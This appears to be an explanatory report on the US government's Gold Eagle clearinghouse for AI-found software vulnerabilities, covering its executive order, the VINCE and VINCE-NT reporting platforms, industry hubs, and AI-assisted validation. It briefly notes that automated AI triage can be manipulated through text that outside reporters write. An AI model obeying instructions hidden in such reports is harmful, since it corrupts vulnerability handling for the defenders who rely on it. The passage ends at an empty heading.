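# How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse pools, validates and prioritizes AI-found vulnerabilities

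## What Gold Eagle is and what it was set up to do

Gold Eagle is a United States government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, many of them found by artificial intelligence. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone defeat its security. The clearinghouse takes in reports of flaws from many finders, checks and sorts them, and passes the results to people who can repair the software or protect the machines that run it. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury Department manages it with contributions from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), CyberScoop reported in *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian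 agencies and private industry defend their networks. Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary.

The program exists because AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Luta Security, a consultancy that specializes in vulnerability disclosure, describes this as a broken balance between finding and fixing. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA made a similar point at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July: as discovery gets cheaper, the hard part becomes validating the findings, coordinating the people concerned and repairing code at scale. (The CVE Program gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.)

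Much of the strain falls on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. A commercial product is supported by its vendor, the company that makes it, while an open-source project relies on a maintainer, a person or group that looks after the code, often unpaid. Stig Palmquist, an open-source panelist at the forum, described maintainers who receive more duplicates and false alarms, in reports with so much generated text that the real findings are harder to assess. By late October some maintainers had stopped accepting AI-generated reports, as Otto reported in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (2026).

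By early August 2026, the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, had taken in 45,207 vulnerabilities since January, according to Olivier (2026) in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*. That was almost as many as in all of 2025, itself a record year. The software company Oracle fixed 1,449 in July alone, up from 309 a year earlier. By mid-November the year's count had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, as Loupia reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). That figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the year's vulnerabilities arrived after the start of August. They may not be quite comparable, because the first covers a single database and the second covers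 all the bodies that number vulnerabilities.

These totals are a poor measure of danger. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the CVE forum that CVE is a naming system, that growth in the catalog partly reflects wider participation in reporting, and that only a small fraction of entries ever need urgent action. The totals also probably understate the workload. Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards pointed out that a finding becomes a CVE record only after human review and coordination. Somebody also has to read the false alarms, duplicates and findings still waiting in a queue, none of which are included in the public number.

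### The life of a vulnerability

Most vulnerabilities start as a mistake that nobody notices, sometimes for years. A criminal or a spy who finds one may keep it secret and write an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. A well-meaning finder usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the custom of telling the vendor or maintainer privately first and publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is a reference work on the process. In July 2026, CISA and four partner organizations issued a guide for software makers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

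An invented case shows the usual order of events. On 1 March a researcher's AI tool finds a flaw in an open-source library that 40 commercial products contain. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer, who spends a week on validation, which means checking that the flaw is real and reproducing it. Two more reports arrive that week, and the maintainer recognizes that they describe the same flaw and merges them, a step called deduplication. The flaw is now under embargo, which means that the few parties who know of it keep it from the public while the maintainer writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The vendors of the 40 products also need time to put the corrected library into their own products and test the result. On 15 April the maintainer and the vendors publish the patch with a description of the flaw and its CVE identifier.

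At that point, the flaw is still open on every machine that lacks the patch. Suppose one of the 40 products runs in a hospital. The hospital is an operator, an organization that runs critical infrastructure, like a bank or a utility. Its technicians cannot restart the equipment until a planned maintenance day on 20 May. For those five weeks they rely on a mitigation, a step that lowers the risk without removing the flaw, such as cutting the machine off from the wider network. Remediation covers both patching and mitigation. If attackers begin to use the flaw in the meantime, CISA may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used.

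AI speeds up the start of this sequence far more than the rest of it. It also makes the embargo less safe. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the CVE forum that organizations may find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Attackers can also rediscover a flaw during the embargo. Publication has become riskier too, because attackers can use AI to produce an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The same article cites the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches trailed exploits by seven days on average.

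Flaws in widely shared components take longer to fix. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, and CISA, private companies and others needed months of joint work to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop. Part of the work was finding out who had the problem, because many commercial products use open-source code and few vendors document which code they use. A central body could plausibly help in such cases, but it is less clear that it could help with most ordinary reports, which a single vendor can handle alone.

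### Section 2(d) of the executive order

Trump's instruction to create the clearinghouse is a single sentence, section 2(d) of his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, the Secretary of the Treasury alone "shall form" the clearinghouse, but must consult three other officials: the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity; the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA; and the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Two later accounts describe the responsibility as shared. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, wrote that the order directed Treasury and CISA together, and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), listed Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.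 That may well be how the work runs in practice, but the order makes Treasury responsible and gives CISA only an advisory role, an arrangement that several security experts dispute.

The order gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse. The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it passed without a public launch, as a commentary in CyberScoop noted the following week. The White House announced the clearinghouse twelve days after the deadline and described it as already operating. Treasury may therefore have met the order's literal terms, which did not require a public announcement.

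The clearinghouse works "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". No company has to report a flaw to it, accept its ranking or install a patch on its advice. The binding part of the order is section 2(c), under which CISA issues directives that civilian federal agencies must follow. It is a little odd that section 2(d) does not mention software vendors, open-source maintainers or independent researchers, who together do most of the finding and nearly all of the fixing.

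Three pairs of duties follow.

- **Coordinate and deconflict scanning.** To scan software is to search its code for flaws, here with AI. Deconfliction, a word from military planning, means arranging who scans which software so that nobody repeats the work.
- **Discover and validate vulnerabilities.** The grammatical subject of "discovers" is the clearinghouse itself. Taken literally, this makes it a finder of flaws as well as a recipient of other people's reports.
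- **Coordinate and prioritize remediation and patch distribution.** The clearinghouse has a part in deciding what gets fixed first and in getting the fixes out. Writing patches is not among its duties, and the order contains no criterion for the ranking.

The sentence does not mention a channel for outside reports, a way to merge duplicates or embargo rules. A clearinghouse could hardly function without these, so the agencies had to settle them afterwards. Most of what they have since made public concerns outside reports and duplicates.

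The order's general provisions limit it further. Everything in it depends on money that Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse, and noted that Treasury had made no specific request for it in its budget for fiscal year 2027. The order leaves each agency's existing legal authority intact, so CISA's own disclosure program continued as before. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a researcher whose report sits unread for months has no claim under it.

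Other sections of the order are relevant to the clearinghouse but do not mention it. Under section 2(c), CISA must make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools may include "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the NSA sets through a classified test. Section 3 provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government use such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. These provisions could give the clearinghouse strong models to search with and help small operators act on its warnings, but the order does not require anyone to link them to the clearinghouse.

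### The announcement of 14 July

The White House (2026) announcement named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and called it "a new operational model for cyber defense". Most of the text is praise from cabinet members. The rest adds a few facts and subtly shifts the order's emphasis.

Open-source software now has a place. The White House credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies with building the system, although it named none of them. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the program would concentrate heavily on open-source code, and that the administration had not identified the participating companies, including the AI firms. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had said that it would take part.)

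The announcement also confirmed that Gold Eagle would rely on the government's existing authorities and resources. Congress had passed no new law and granted no new money for it. According to the announcement, Gold Eagle had "already begun" to take in and rank vulnerabilities and to "coordinate scanning verifications". The last phrase is unclear and could mean checking what the scans found or checking that the scans took place.

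A more consequential change is in what the clearinghouse provides. Under the order, it coordinates the distribution of patches, whereas the announcement describes it as delivering "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" to defenders in government and industry. With only information about a fix, the hospital in the invented case still has to get the patch from its vendor and find a day to install it. The word "threat" also widens the scope, because threat information normally covers attackers and their methods as well as flaws in code.

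Officials told reporters more that day than the White House put in writing, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* has the fullest account. A senior White House official said the clearinghouse would keep people from wasting resources on scanning for or fixing the same vulnerabilities, and would ensure that findings were validated. A team of engineers from industry and government would then "triage, prioritize, and fix" them. This goes beyond the order, which has the clearinghouse coordinate repairs, and beyond the announcement, which doesn't mention such a team. The official also said that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and other closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) would be used in the search. The administrators were still creating a system to pass vulnerabilities to the right people without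 leaks, according to the official.

On its launch day, Gold Eagle could take in vulnerabilities, but the output stage of its workflow was unfinished. That is understandable for a project six weeks old, and intake is the natural stage to build first. The phrase "already operative" in The Record's report therefore applied to only part of the workflow.

### CISA's fact sheet of 14 August

A month later, CISA published a fact sheet that described the clearinghouse more narrowly. Gold Eagle was now "a software capability" for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Ingestion means taking reports in. Neither the order nor the announcement had mentioned deduplication, which was now one of three core functions.

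The fact sheet is more useful than the earlier documents on how Gold Eagle works with VINCE, the web platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Jamison writes that Gold Eagle helps with the initial triage, the rough sorting of new reports, and that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure lead to a case in VINCE. Finders with a conventional report should keep using VINCE directly, according to the passages reproduced in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CISA also presented Gold Eagle as a supplement to existing work by companies and the security community. In an accompanying release, which GovCIO Media & Research quoted in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the agency spoke of "new tooling that supports the core VINCE platform".

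Wiley Rein's summary includes a later step in the process, the faster delivery of validated information to vendors, operators and federal agencies. It also includes CISA's advice that organizations "automate prioritization wherever possible", but this reads as a recommendation to everyone who handles vulnerabilities and does not explain how Gold Eagle ranks them. The parts of the fact sheet that these accounts quote do not cover dividing up the scanning or the government's own search for flaws. Those two tasks correspond to three of the order's six verbs, if one counts "coordinates" for scanning, "deconflicts" and "discovers".

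The change seems to reflect two uses of the same name, one for a program that Treasury leads and one for the software that CISA contributes to it, with CISA describing its own share. CISA said in the fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, which would be a strange thing to say of a piece of software, and an agency has no reason to describe another department's duties. The change could also be read as a retreat, because the White House promised a new model of national defense and the agencies used existing staff and money to build a sorting tool in front of an existing platform, but that reading fits the documents less well.

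However, it does not settle how much of the larger program exists. Treasury holds the duty under section 2(d) and would be the natural source for a description of the whole program, but the most specific official document so far came from CISA and covers the handling of reports. The only public information about the scanning and the engineering team is the order's brief wording and what officials told journalists in July. A company deciding whether to take part can be fairly confident that its reports would be sorted, but it has much less information about whether someone would then help write the patch.

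The table follows a vulnerability through the clearinghouse and separates what official documents establish from what officials and their contractor have told reporters. The last column lists what neither has explained.

| Step | Official document | Remark to reporters | Not publicly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up the scanning | Order and announcement name the aim | It should prevent wasted effort, an official told The Record | Who assigns the software, and how |
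| Searching for flaws with AI | Order names the duty | Mythos and other closed models will help, an official told CyberScoop and others | Who runs the models, and on which code |
| Taking in reports | Announcement and fact sheet | Anyone can report through VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive | How many reports have arrived |
| Validation | Order and fact sheet | Under way in July, an official told The Record | The test a finding must pass |
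| Removing duplicates | Fact sheet | None | How the system matches reports |
| Ranking | Order and announcement name the duty | Automation and AI will help, VINCE's operator told Cybersecurity Dive | The criteria |
| Writing the fix | Order covers coordination only | Government and industry engineers will do it, an official told The Record | Who the engineers are, and who pays them |
| Delivery to operators | Order, announcement and fact sheet name the aim | System still in preparation in July, an official told The Record | Who receives what, and when |

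## Reporting a vulnerability: where a finding goes first

Gold Eagle seems to accept reports in two ways. A person with a single flaw to report fills in a form on VINCE, CISA's disclosure platform, and a coordinator decides whether to open a case. An organization whose AI tools produce findings in bulk can send them through Gold Eagle's own sorting software. VINCE has a public form and a manual, but the government has published very little about how to use the bulk channel.

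Some flaws enter the federal pool without anyone reporting them. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) lists three sources of flaws for the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA's disclosure work: direct reports from researchers or vendors, searches of published material, and CISA's own analysis.

### How a report moves through VINCE

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, built VINCE with CISA's sponsorship. The center has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It used email for this until 2020, when it switched to VINCE, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates.

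Anyone may report a flaw, with or without an account. Reporters with an account can follow the report's progress and join the later discussion. Those without one may have no further part in the case, because CERT/CC may not have their contact details. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* accepts a pseudonym and suggests a free webmail address for people who would rather not give their own.

The form has fields for the product's name and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and the tools or techniques used to find the flaw. Any mention of an AI model would naturally go in that last field. CERT/CC also wants a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real, where possible. The longer fields hold up to 20,000 characters each, and the reporter can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. One form can cover several flaws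 in the same product.

Unless told otherwise, CERT/CC passes the reporter's contact details to the vendor and credits the reporter in anything it publishes. It keeps the contents of a separate comments box private from vendors and the public. The product field should contain nothing sensitive, because its contents go into an acknowledgment email.

That email includes a tracking number, and CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains that the report is now marked "Pending". Coordinators can ask the reporter questions at this point, and the reporter can add comments or files. How long this stage lasts depends largely on how many analysts are available.

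CERT/CC coordinates only some of the flaws people report to it. It considers whether the vendor has gone silent, typically for about two weeks, whether the flaw affects several vendors, which one reporter would struggle to coordinate alone, and whether it could cause damage across a country or the world. It also considers whether the vendor and reporter need a mediator, whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous, and whether the vendor has failed to document a critical fix properly. Bean explains that an analyst on the Idaho team also checks existing CVE records and old cases to make sure the finding is new, then opens a case and connects the vendor with the researcher.

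An affected vendor learns of the case by email. For example, CERT/CC's *VU#305509 New Vulnerability Report* tells a software maker that one of its products reportedly contains a vulnerability and asks it to create an account, which it needs to see the details. The message also explains how to confirm that it is genuine, which is sensible because an unexpected email about a security flaw looks a lot like a scam.

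Each account belongs to an individual, and CERT/CC or the vendor's administrator adds that person to a vendor group. If CERT/CC has no existing basis for trusting someone, it runs a two-person check first. A company that hears about a case from a participant can ask to join, but must explain why it should be included.

Each case has a shared discussion page where everyone in the case can see which coordinators, reporters and vendors are taking part, read the coordinators' summary, and add posts or files. According to CERT/CC's manual, VINCE's private inbox reaches only the coordinators, so vendors cannot use it to write to the reporter or to each other. A vendor that wants to press the reporter for a longer embargo must therefore do so in front of the other participants, ask a coordinator to help, or go outside the platform.

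For each flaw, the vendor marks its product's status as affected, unaffected or unknown, and can add a statement. It may share these with the other participants before publication. The coordinators approve the status and the statement, usually circulate a draft of the public note with an expected release date, and take comments on the draft.

### "VINTS", VINCE and the new intake system

Reporters at the White House briefing on 14 July described the software differently. CyberScoop described a new platform, "VINTS", which officials had developed with SEI to receive outside reports. The Record reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described an "intake portion" that SEI had helped to build and, separately, VINTS, a hub for coordinating work and passing on results. Cybersecurity Dive called VINCE the core of the program and reported that anyone could use it to send a vulnerability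 to Gold Eagle.

Both outlets that wrote "VINTS" spelled it out as Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, the acronym for which is VINCE. They probably misheard the name on a press call. Officials may have said "VINCE-NT", the name of a successor that CISA launched in September, which would explain why they called the platform new. But they also said, two months before VINCE-NT opened, that the system was already taking in vulnerabilities.

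It is less clear which system sends reports to the other. The law firm K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and routes selected ones to VINCE, but Steptoe, another law firm, says the reports go from VINCE to Gold Eagle. Steptoe adds that reported flaws and suggested fixes then appear publicly on VINCE. That can't be right for a flaw under embargo, since CERT/CC's manual describes a discussion among invited participants, with publication at the end.

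CISA's August material supports K&L Gates's view that findings go from Gold Eagle to VINCE. Jamison reported that CISA called Gold Eagle an additional reporting channel that leads to cases in VINCE, needed because the volume of AI findings calls for tools beyond that platform. Cairncross's phrase "intake portion" also fits this arrangement. CISA's account deserves more weight than a law firm's reading of the launch publicity because CISA helps run the clearinghouse and sponsors VINCE.

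SEI's description differs slightly from CISA's. Paul Ruggiero of SEI told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would receive reports on this scale, and that automated tools, including AI, would sort and rank them before CERT/CC saw any. The two accounts agree if the new sorting software is what CISA calls Gold Eagle and SEI counts it as part of VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research also described the clearinghouse as working within VINCE. In both accounts, software sorts the reports before a human coordinator takes over.

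A single report through the ordinary form may pass through the same software. In guidance quoted by *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA said Gold Eagle would increase CISA's ability to triage incoming reports within VINCE, and it made no exception for reports from individuals. But CISA also advised people with traditional disclosures to stay with VINCE, which implies that they don't need to deal with Gold Eagle themselves.

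A bulk channel is necessary because the ordinary form would take too long to use for many findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer has 6,000 findings in 2,000 products. It would have to fill in at least 2,000 forms, which would take at least 500 hours at 15 minutes each, not including CERT/CC's time to read them.

### The move to VINCE-NT

VINCE-NT, short for "New Technology", went live on 17 September 2026, the date CISA had set. French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA now hosts, pays for and manages the platform itself. Carnegie Mellon hosted it previously.

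CISA promises a clearer reporting form, better triage, secure file sharing and more automation in publishing advisories. The new system calls vendors and maintainers "suppliers", products "components" and researchers "reporters". Its records of whether a product is affected are also more formal and closer to the standard formats for security advisories and CVE records, which could help operators whose software reads such records automatically. French asked CISA for more detail on the security improvements and the automation but had received no answer by publication.

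CISA planned to move active cases to the new platform over the following weeks, with a coordinator telling each participant the date (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). Inactive cases stay on the old platform.

French describes VINCE-NT as a replacement for VINCE, but a notice on CERT/CC's reporting form is more precise. People may continue to contact CERT/CC and use the old VINCE. After 17 November, however, every report to CISA must go through VINCE-NT, and CISA manages all its own cases there. So there are now two platforms with nearly the same name, and a finder who expects CISA to act needs the new one. CISA's August advice to "continue to use VINCE" is out of date for that purpose. (A separate CISA platform handles flaws in civilian federal agencies' own systems.)

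French, Poireault and CERT/CC's notice don't mention Gold Eagle, and VINCE-NT seems to predate the clearinghouse. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House budget office approved a public form for a "CISA Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Platform", which CISA had first announced in October 2024. If that platform became VINCE-NT, as seems likely, CISA was planning it at least 19 months before Trump signed the order.

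Gold Eagle's software probably feeds VINCE-NT now, because CISA handles its cases there and says the new platform connects better with its internal tools. CISA has not publicly confirmed the link. It is also unclear whether reports from Gold Eagle still go to CERT/CC, as SEI said in August, or directly to CISA's own team. The destination determines which organization's staff read the report and which organization holds details of the unpatched flaw.

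### Who contributes findings

Reporting to Gold Eagle appears to be separate from participating in it, since anyone can report but participants apply. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, announced two days after the launch that it was involved. Its members could apply by email to join directly, according to the announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The announcement describes WaterISAC's role as following developments and passing useful information to its members, and does not mention contributing findings.

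Anthropic is the only AI developer reported to have made a commitment, and Cybersecurity Dive did not explain whether the company would supply findings, engineers or access to its models. The plan to search for flaws with Mythos and other closed models doesn't show what Anthropic would supply, because the government could use a model as an ordinary customer. The relationship was also awkward. The Record reported that the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Claude Fable 5 offline over security worries a month before the launch, and relaxed the order only weeks later.

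The White House declined to name the open-source partners and infrastructure companies taking part, Gold reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. It also hasn't named any AI developer besides Anthropic whose models it uses. The law firm K&L Gates expects banks to be among the first that the government approaches, given Treasury's role.

There may be good reasons not to name the participants publicly, since attackers could use the list to choose targets. But a finder deciding whether to share an unpatched flaw has a legitimate interest in knowing who else will see it. The industry hubs have been more open about their backers.

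### The vendor, an industry hub or Gold Eagle

For most flaws, the vendor or maintainer is still the right first contact. They can change the official code, and telling only them minimizes how many people know about the flaw. CERT/CC's two-week guideline for silent vendors also assumes that the finder has already tried to reach them. Direct reporting works badly when maintainers are absent or overwhelmed, or when many companies use the affected component. Industry groups set up three hubs for open-source software in mid-2026, mainly for such cases.

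**Akrites** is a Linux Foundation project supported by Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies. Its members privately validate vulnerabilities, coordinate patches with the original project's maintainers, and synchronize disclosure, according to InfoQ (2026). Akrites also acts as a maintainer of last resort, able to deliver fixes for packages that no one maintains any more. Its founders want to judge the effort by "patch deployment, not publication", SecurityWeek reported, because attackers can use AI to identify a flaw from its published patch. In the Linux Foundation's launch announcement, Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, praised the project for fixing flaws in the original code while leaving maintainers in control.

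The case for Akrites is strongest when a project has no active maintainer, or when many companies would otherwise write their own competing patches. Its reliance on secrecy is more contentious. Jonathan Corbet, a longtime Linux developer and journalist, argued that flaws AI models can find are not really secret, and that treating them as secret may just slow down the fixes. One reply to Corbet countered that once people have dealt with the easy flaws, finding the rest takes more than access to a leading model. Both may be right about different flaws, but a finder usually cannot tell whether other people's models will soon find a given flaw.

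Another worry is that Akrites could duplicate the private mailing list that Linux distributions already use to coordinate fixes before publication. Albert Veli wrote on a security list hosted by Openwall (2026) that Akrites sounded similar, and he hoped the two would cooperate instead of running parallel processes.

**Athena** is a coalition led by Chainguard, Lorenc's company. Chainguard says members submit findings through an encrypted portal. Athena merges duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code, checks whether the latest version already fixes it, and publishes the results in a private feed. It then builds hardened versions of the affected projects, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure. According to Chainguard's July release, security companies can join the feed as "cyber partners" if they build detections or mitigations, or deploy fixes to real systems at scale.

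Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reported that the coalition had more than two dozen members at launch, including JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare. Lorenc said that it had processed over 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects. These are the company's own figures, and they don't give the share of findings that were fixed, since one patch may close several findings and some findings may be duplicates or false alarms. Even so, Athena had published more about its output than Gold Eagle did at its launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* reported that Chainguard compared Athena to the clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for.

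Athena appeals to members because it gives them a head start, but this is also its main drawback. A bank in the coalition can protect itself a month early, while a small hospital outside it may have to wait for the public patch. Chainguard partly addresses this through partners that sit in front of much of the internet. They block attacks before disclosure, which can protect outsiders too. This helps against attacks that cross the partners' networks, but presumably does much less when an attacker reaches a machine from inside a hospital.

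**Lightwell** comes from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which have committed $5 billion to securing the supply of open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, writes in the company's *Gold Eagle* that, among the hubs, Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena orchestrates findings, and Lightwell "sells the fix". By that description, Lightwell matters more to a company that needs secure versions of the code it uses than to a researcher with a flaw to report.

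Moussouris thinks that Gold Eagle overlaps all three and may therefore add to the confusion it was meant to reduce. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, went further and told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and the government had no need to step in. (Corridor is a founding member of Athena.)

Lorenc is more accommodating, although his company also has a stake. He doubts that anyone will think of Gold Eagle first, "but it's a place you go when you know something needs national coordination". He expects every finder to end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", and he hopes that the hubs and the government will cooperate. This seems the most sensible division of labor. A typing error in one company's billing software doesn't require federal involvement. But when a flaw affects water utilities,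 hospitals and banks at once, the government may know which attackers are interested, and it can contact operators that have never heard of Akrites.

The risks of sending a flaw to Gold Eagle depend on the sender. A company may worry about liability, and any sender has reason to ask how well the government protects a store of unpatched flaws. K&L Gates also warns that if a company has its own disclosure program, its embargo dates could conflict with the federal ones. For attacks already under way, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises victims to use the usual incident channels instead.

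### An invented case: one library in 300 products

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that reads document files. Two volunteers maintain the library, and 300 commercial products contain it, including some hospital and water-treatment systems. The researcher writes to the volunteers privately on day 1, and they reply on day 3 that they can have a patch ready in three weeks.

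The volunteers can fix the library, but they have no list of the companies that use it. The researcher therefore has good reason to involve a coordinator at once instead of waiting for the two-week mark, and she wants CISA to act because critical infrastructure is at risk. She reports the flaw through VINCE-NT on day 4. In her report, she names the library and the version she tested, describes the flaw, and notes that the volunteers are already working on a fix. She also explains why she thinks hospitals and water utilities are exposed, since an analyst might not guess this from the name of an obscure library.

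A coordinator who opens a case must decide when to tell the vendors. If all 300 join immediately with three people each, 900 people will know about a flaw that has no patch. The coordinator might begin with the 30 vendors that supply hospitals and utilities, so that only 90 people know, and invite the rest once the patch exists. The other 270 vendors then have less time to test it. By the planned publication date, 180 vendors have marked their products as affected and 70 as unaffected, while 50 have answered "unknown" or not at all. Operators that use those 50 vendors' products would be wise to assume the products are vulnerable.

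The researcher's choice would change if the facts were different. If the volunteers had abandoned the library years ago, a coordinator could still warn the vendors, but someone would have to write the patch, which Akrites offers to do. If she worked for a member of Athena, her employer could get a hardened version early, and she would want to know what happened to the vendors outside the coalition. If an AI developer had found the flaw among thousands of others, Gold Eagle's bulk channel would make more sense than a form, as long as the developer marked this one as urgent.

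Sending the report to the volunteers, Akrites, Athena and CISA on day 1 would protect her if one of them didn't respond, but all four could then spend time checking the same flaw, possibly under four different embargo dates. If she does tell more than one of them, she should name the others in each report and include any tracking number she has received.

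## Validating reports and removing duplicates

CISA lists validation and deduplication among Gold Eagle's main functions but has published almost nothing about how the software performs them. Jamison, summarizing CISA's August material, wrote that Gold Eagle supports validation and should reduce duplicates. "Supports" could mean anything from running a proof of concept to checking that the sender filled in every field. CISA has not said what evidence a finding needs, which AI models sort the findings, or how often they make mistakes.

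It is unclear which system validates reports. In July, Cairncross described validation as part of the coordination hub's work, according to The Record. A month later, CISA said Gold Eagle's own software does it. If a vendor or researcher stops responding, CISA's human coordinators can ask a "V&V Lab" (presumably short for verification and validation) to check a patch or proposed mitigation, according to the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). CISA has not said publicly whether the lab also tests findings from Gold Eagle.

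In the absence of a published method, the best guide is general practice in the trade.

### Checking that a report is real

A validator first tries to reproduce the fault by installing the version named in the report, following the reporter's steps, and checking whether the software misbehaves as described. The version matters because a later release may already have removed the flaw. A failed attempt does not rule out the fault, which may appear only with a setting that the reporter forgot to mention.

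The validator then checks whether an attacker could trigger the fault. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) uses a program crash to illustrate the difference between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug. The crash is a vulnerability if an attacker can send the input that causes it, but an ordinary bug if it happens only when the program reads a damaged internal configuration file. To tell these apart, the validator has to know whom the software is supposed to trust. Respondents to a survey at the CVE Program's July forum complained about AI-assisted reports that ignored this and presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

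The validator next determines whether an attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, read private data or take control of the machine. This stage requires only enough detail to decide whether the flaw affects security, and its severity can be scored later. Even whether it affects security can be hard to judge from code alone, because an operator may have put a login page or a firewall in front of the vulnerable part, and a model that reads only the source code cannot detect that.

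Finally, the validator searches CVE records, earlier cases and the reports still in the queue to check that the finding is new. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that projects make many security fixes without any public report, so a model can present a flaw that has already been fixed as new, and no public record will show otherwise. Testing the current version catches most such cases, because the flaw no longer occurs there.

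"Validated" can therefore describe very different amounts of evidence. Galea Curmi and Wilde use a six-step scale. The first step is a model's unverified report. A finding reaches the second step when the same model rereads the code and reaches the same conclusion, and the third when a different model reviews the claim and fails to refute it. The fourth step requires a proof of concept that works on a private copy of the software, and the fifth requires the proof to work on the vulnerable code and fail on the patched code. The sixth is confirmation by the maintainer or a CVE record. The researchers contact a maintainer only once they have a working proof. Gold Eagle would be easier to judge if CISA published a similar scale, because vendors would know how much checking remained.

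### What AI can check and what people still decide

AI is well suited to the laborious parts of validation. Forum participants reported using it to reproduce faults, test whether a flaw is exploitable, compare findings with existing records and translate reports. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described a tool called MINT that first checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, a check that some AI-written reports fail. MINT then assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a human maintainer, who makes the decision.

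Models are less dependable when they have to explain a flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that they often reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. A maintainer who trusts the explanation may then repair the wrong code. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that models are better at recognizing vulnerable code than at naming the specific type of weakness. These errors also affect deduplication, because a sorter that misunderstands a flaw's cause will compare it with the wrong reports.

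Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that automated triage can fail without visible signs and that people can manipulate it. A clearinghouse that accepts reports from anyone should take this warning seriously, because strangers write the text its models process.

The remaining decisions depend on what a project promises its users. A maintainer may agree that a fault is real and still accept the risk. Outsiders can't make that decision by running a test, but running one first can save the maintainer a lot of time.

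### How accurate AI-written reports are

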